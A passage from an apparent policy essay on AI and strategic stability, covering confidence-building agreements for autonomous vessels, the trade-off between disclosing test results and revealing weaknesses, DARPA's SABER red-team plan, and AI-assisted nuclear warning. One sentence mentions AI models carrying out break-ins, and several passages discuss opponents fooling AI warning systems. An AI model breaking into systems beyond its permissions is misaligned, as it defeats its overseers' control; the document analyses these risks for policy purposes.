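Confidence-building measures are steps that states take to avoid a war that none of them wants, such as hotlines, advance notices and rules for military encounters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their ships and set up regular meetings to discuss problems. Horowitz proposes a similar agreement on autonomous systems. States would share information about the systems they deploy, so that an accident involving one would be less likely to look like an attack.

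*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, describes the idea in more detail. It suggests rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces, markings that show how autonomous each craft is, and a hotline for incidents. One possible rule is that an autonomous vessel may fire only if someone fires at it first. A rival can check whether a vessel follows that rule by watching what it does, which avoids much of the difficulty of inspecting software.

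An arrangement like this could help after a failure that neither side foresaw. If an uncrewed vessel rammed a patrol boat, the two militaries would already have a channel for discussing it and a shared idea of normal behaviour. The side that owned the vessel would still have trouble proving that the collision was an accident, because an attacker would also call it an accident. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and thinks the 1972 agreement reduced risk only mildly.

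The record of later agreements is mixed. China and the United States signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. Border agreements between China and India did not prevent their clashes in 2020, although CNAS thinks the agreements probably saved lives, since both sides mostly avoided using firearms. Rules fail more completely when obeying them is dangerous. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures before sinking merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to follow these procedures, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

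CNAS also considers a promise to keep humans in control of every nuclear launch. This would rule out automated retaliation, so leaders who fear a surprise attack would lose any reassurance it gives them. CNAS doubts that cheating would matter much, because states would sign only if they already intended to keep humans in control. The same reasoning suggests the promise would change little in the states that worry their rivals most.

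### The disclosure problem

A state that published its test results could reassure a rival who feared a mistaken launch, but it could also show the rival where to attack. In the earlier example of a warning system with flaws in ten places, an opponent who could check only one place had a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw that engineers had missed. An opponent who read a report listing the nine repairs would know to check the tenth place.

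Openness about test methods has another drawback, since a rival could use them to build better weapons. CNAS argues that states have to weigh the danger of a rival's AI working well against the danger of it failing. For nuclear warning software, failure seems to be the greater danger. A false alarm in Russia could kill Americans, so the United States benefits if Russian warning systems are reliable. But better software for finding missile launchers threatens the other side's second-strike capability, and the same test methods may improve both kinds of software.

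Reassuring statements are also hard to believe. A government can publish its successes and keep its failures secret, and a rival cannot check its claims without seeing the system. CNAS suggests describing the testing process in general terms, as the United States already does with its legal reviews of new weapons, without releasing individual reviews. This reveals little, but it does not do much to reassure a suspicious rival.

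Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would be those that improve safety without improving capability. He compares them to permissive action links, the locks that prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A country can give a rival the design for such a lock without making the rival's weapons more powerful. He says nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be.

SABER could provide some evidence on how much secrecy protects a system, because DARPA plans to give its red team different amounts of information about the systems it attacks. If a team with full documents succeeded 60% of the time and a team with none succeeded only 10%, disclosure would greatly help attackers. If the team without documents succeeded 55% of the time instead, secrecy would be protecting little and the government could be more open without adding much risk.

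Reports of past incidents may be easier to share than lists of current weaknesses, at least once engineers have fixed the faults. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case. Nuclear-armed states might also learn from each other's disclosures, but admitting a false alarm could make their threats of retaliation look less credible.

### The cost of refusing AI

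A government that kept AI out of anything connected with nuclear weapons would avoid AI's weaknesses, but it would still have those of older equipment and tired people. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened without modern AI, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misread a display that was correct. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for NTI and concluded that new technology could increase confidence in warnings as well as threaten it. They want the United States to emphasise new designs when it modernises its nuclear systems, instead of replacing each Cold War system with a similar one.

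Whether a new AI warning system is safer than an old one depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the old system raises an accidental false alarm in one crisis in 1,000, and an opponent can induce one just as often. The new system cuts accidental alarms to one crisis in 100,000, but opponents can fool it in one crisis in 100. Accidental alarms fall by 99%, but total false alarms rise to about five times the old level. The new system would be safer overall if engineers could bring the induced rate below about one in 500, but peacetime tests would not show whether they had.

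Some uses of AI make the choice less stark. A military could keep its existing warning system and add an AI program that can cast doubt on an alarm but cannot raise or confirm one. Suppose the program uses a separate source of evidence, rejects 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine ones. In the crisis where only 17% of alarms were genuine, about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be genuine. If an opponent found a way to make the program accept every alarm, that share would fall back to 17%.

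The program could still do harm by hiding a real attack, especially if the country using it has exposed missiles. Officers might also trust an alarm more because the program had not flagged it as doubtful. Training would have to make clear that the lack of a flag does not confirm the alarm.

A nuclear command that used no AI would still be exposed to a rival's AI. Shaw and colleagues warn that an opponent could use AI and personal data to send tailored messages that deceive, harass or blackmail the people who run nuclear forces. These messages could reach private phones and accounts that no military network monitors. The United States already screens people with nuclear duties for reliability. In an essay for the FAS roundtable, the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda argued that this screening will have to expand as AI enters nuclear command, partly because using AI systems can change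 how people behave.
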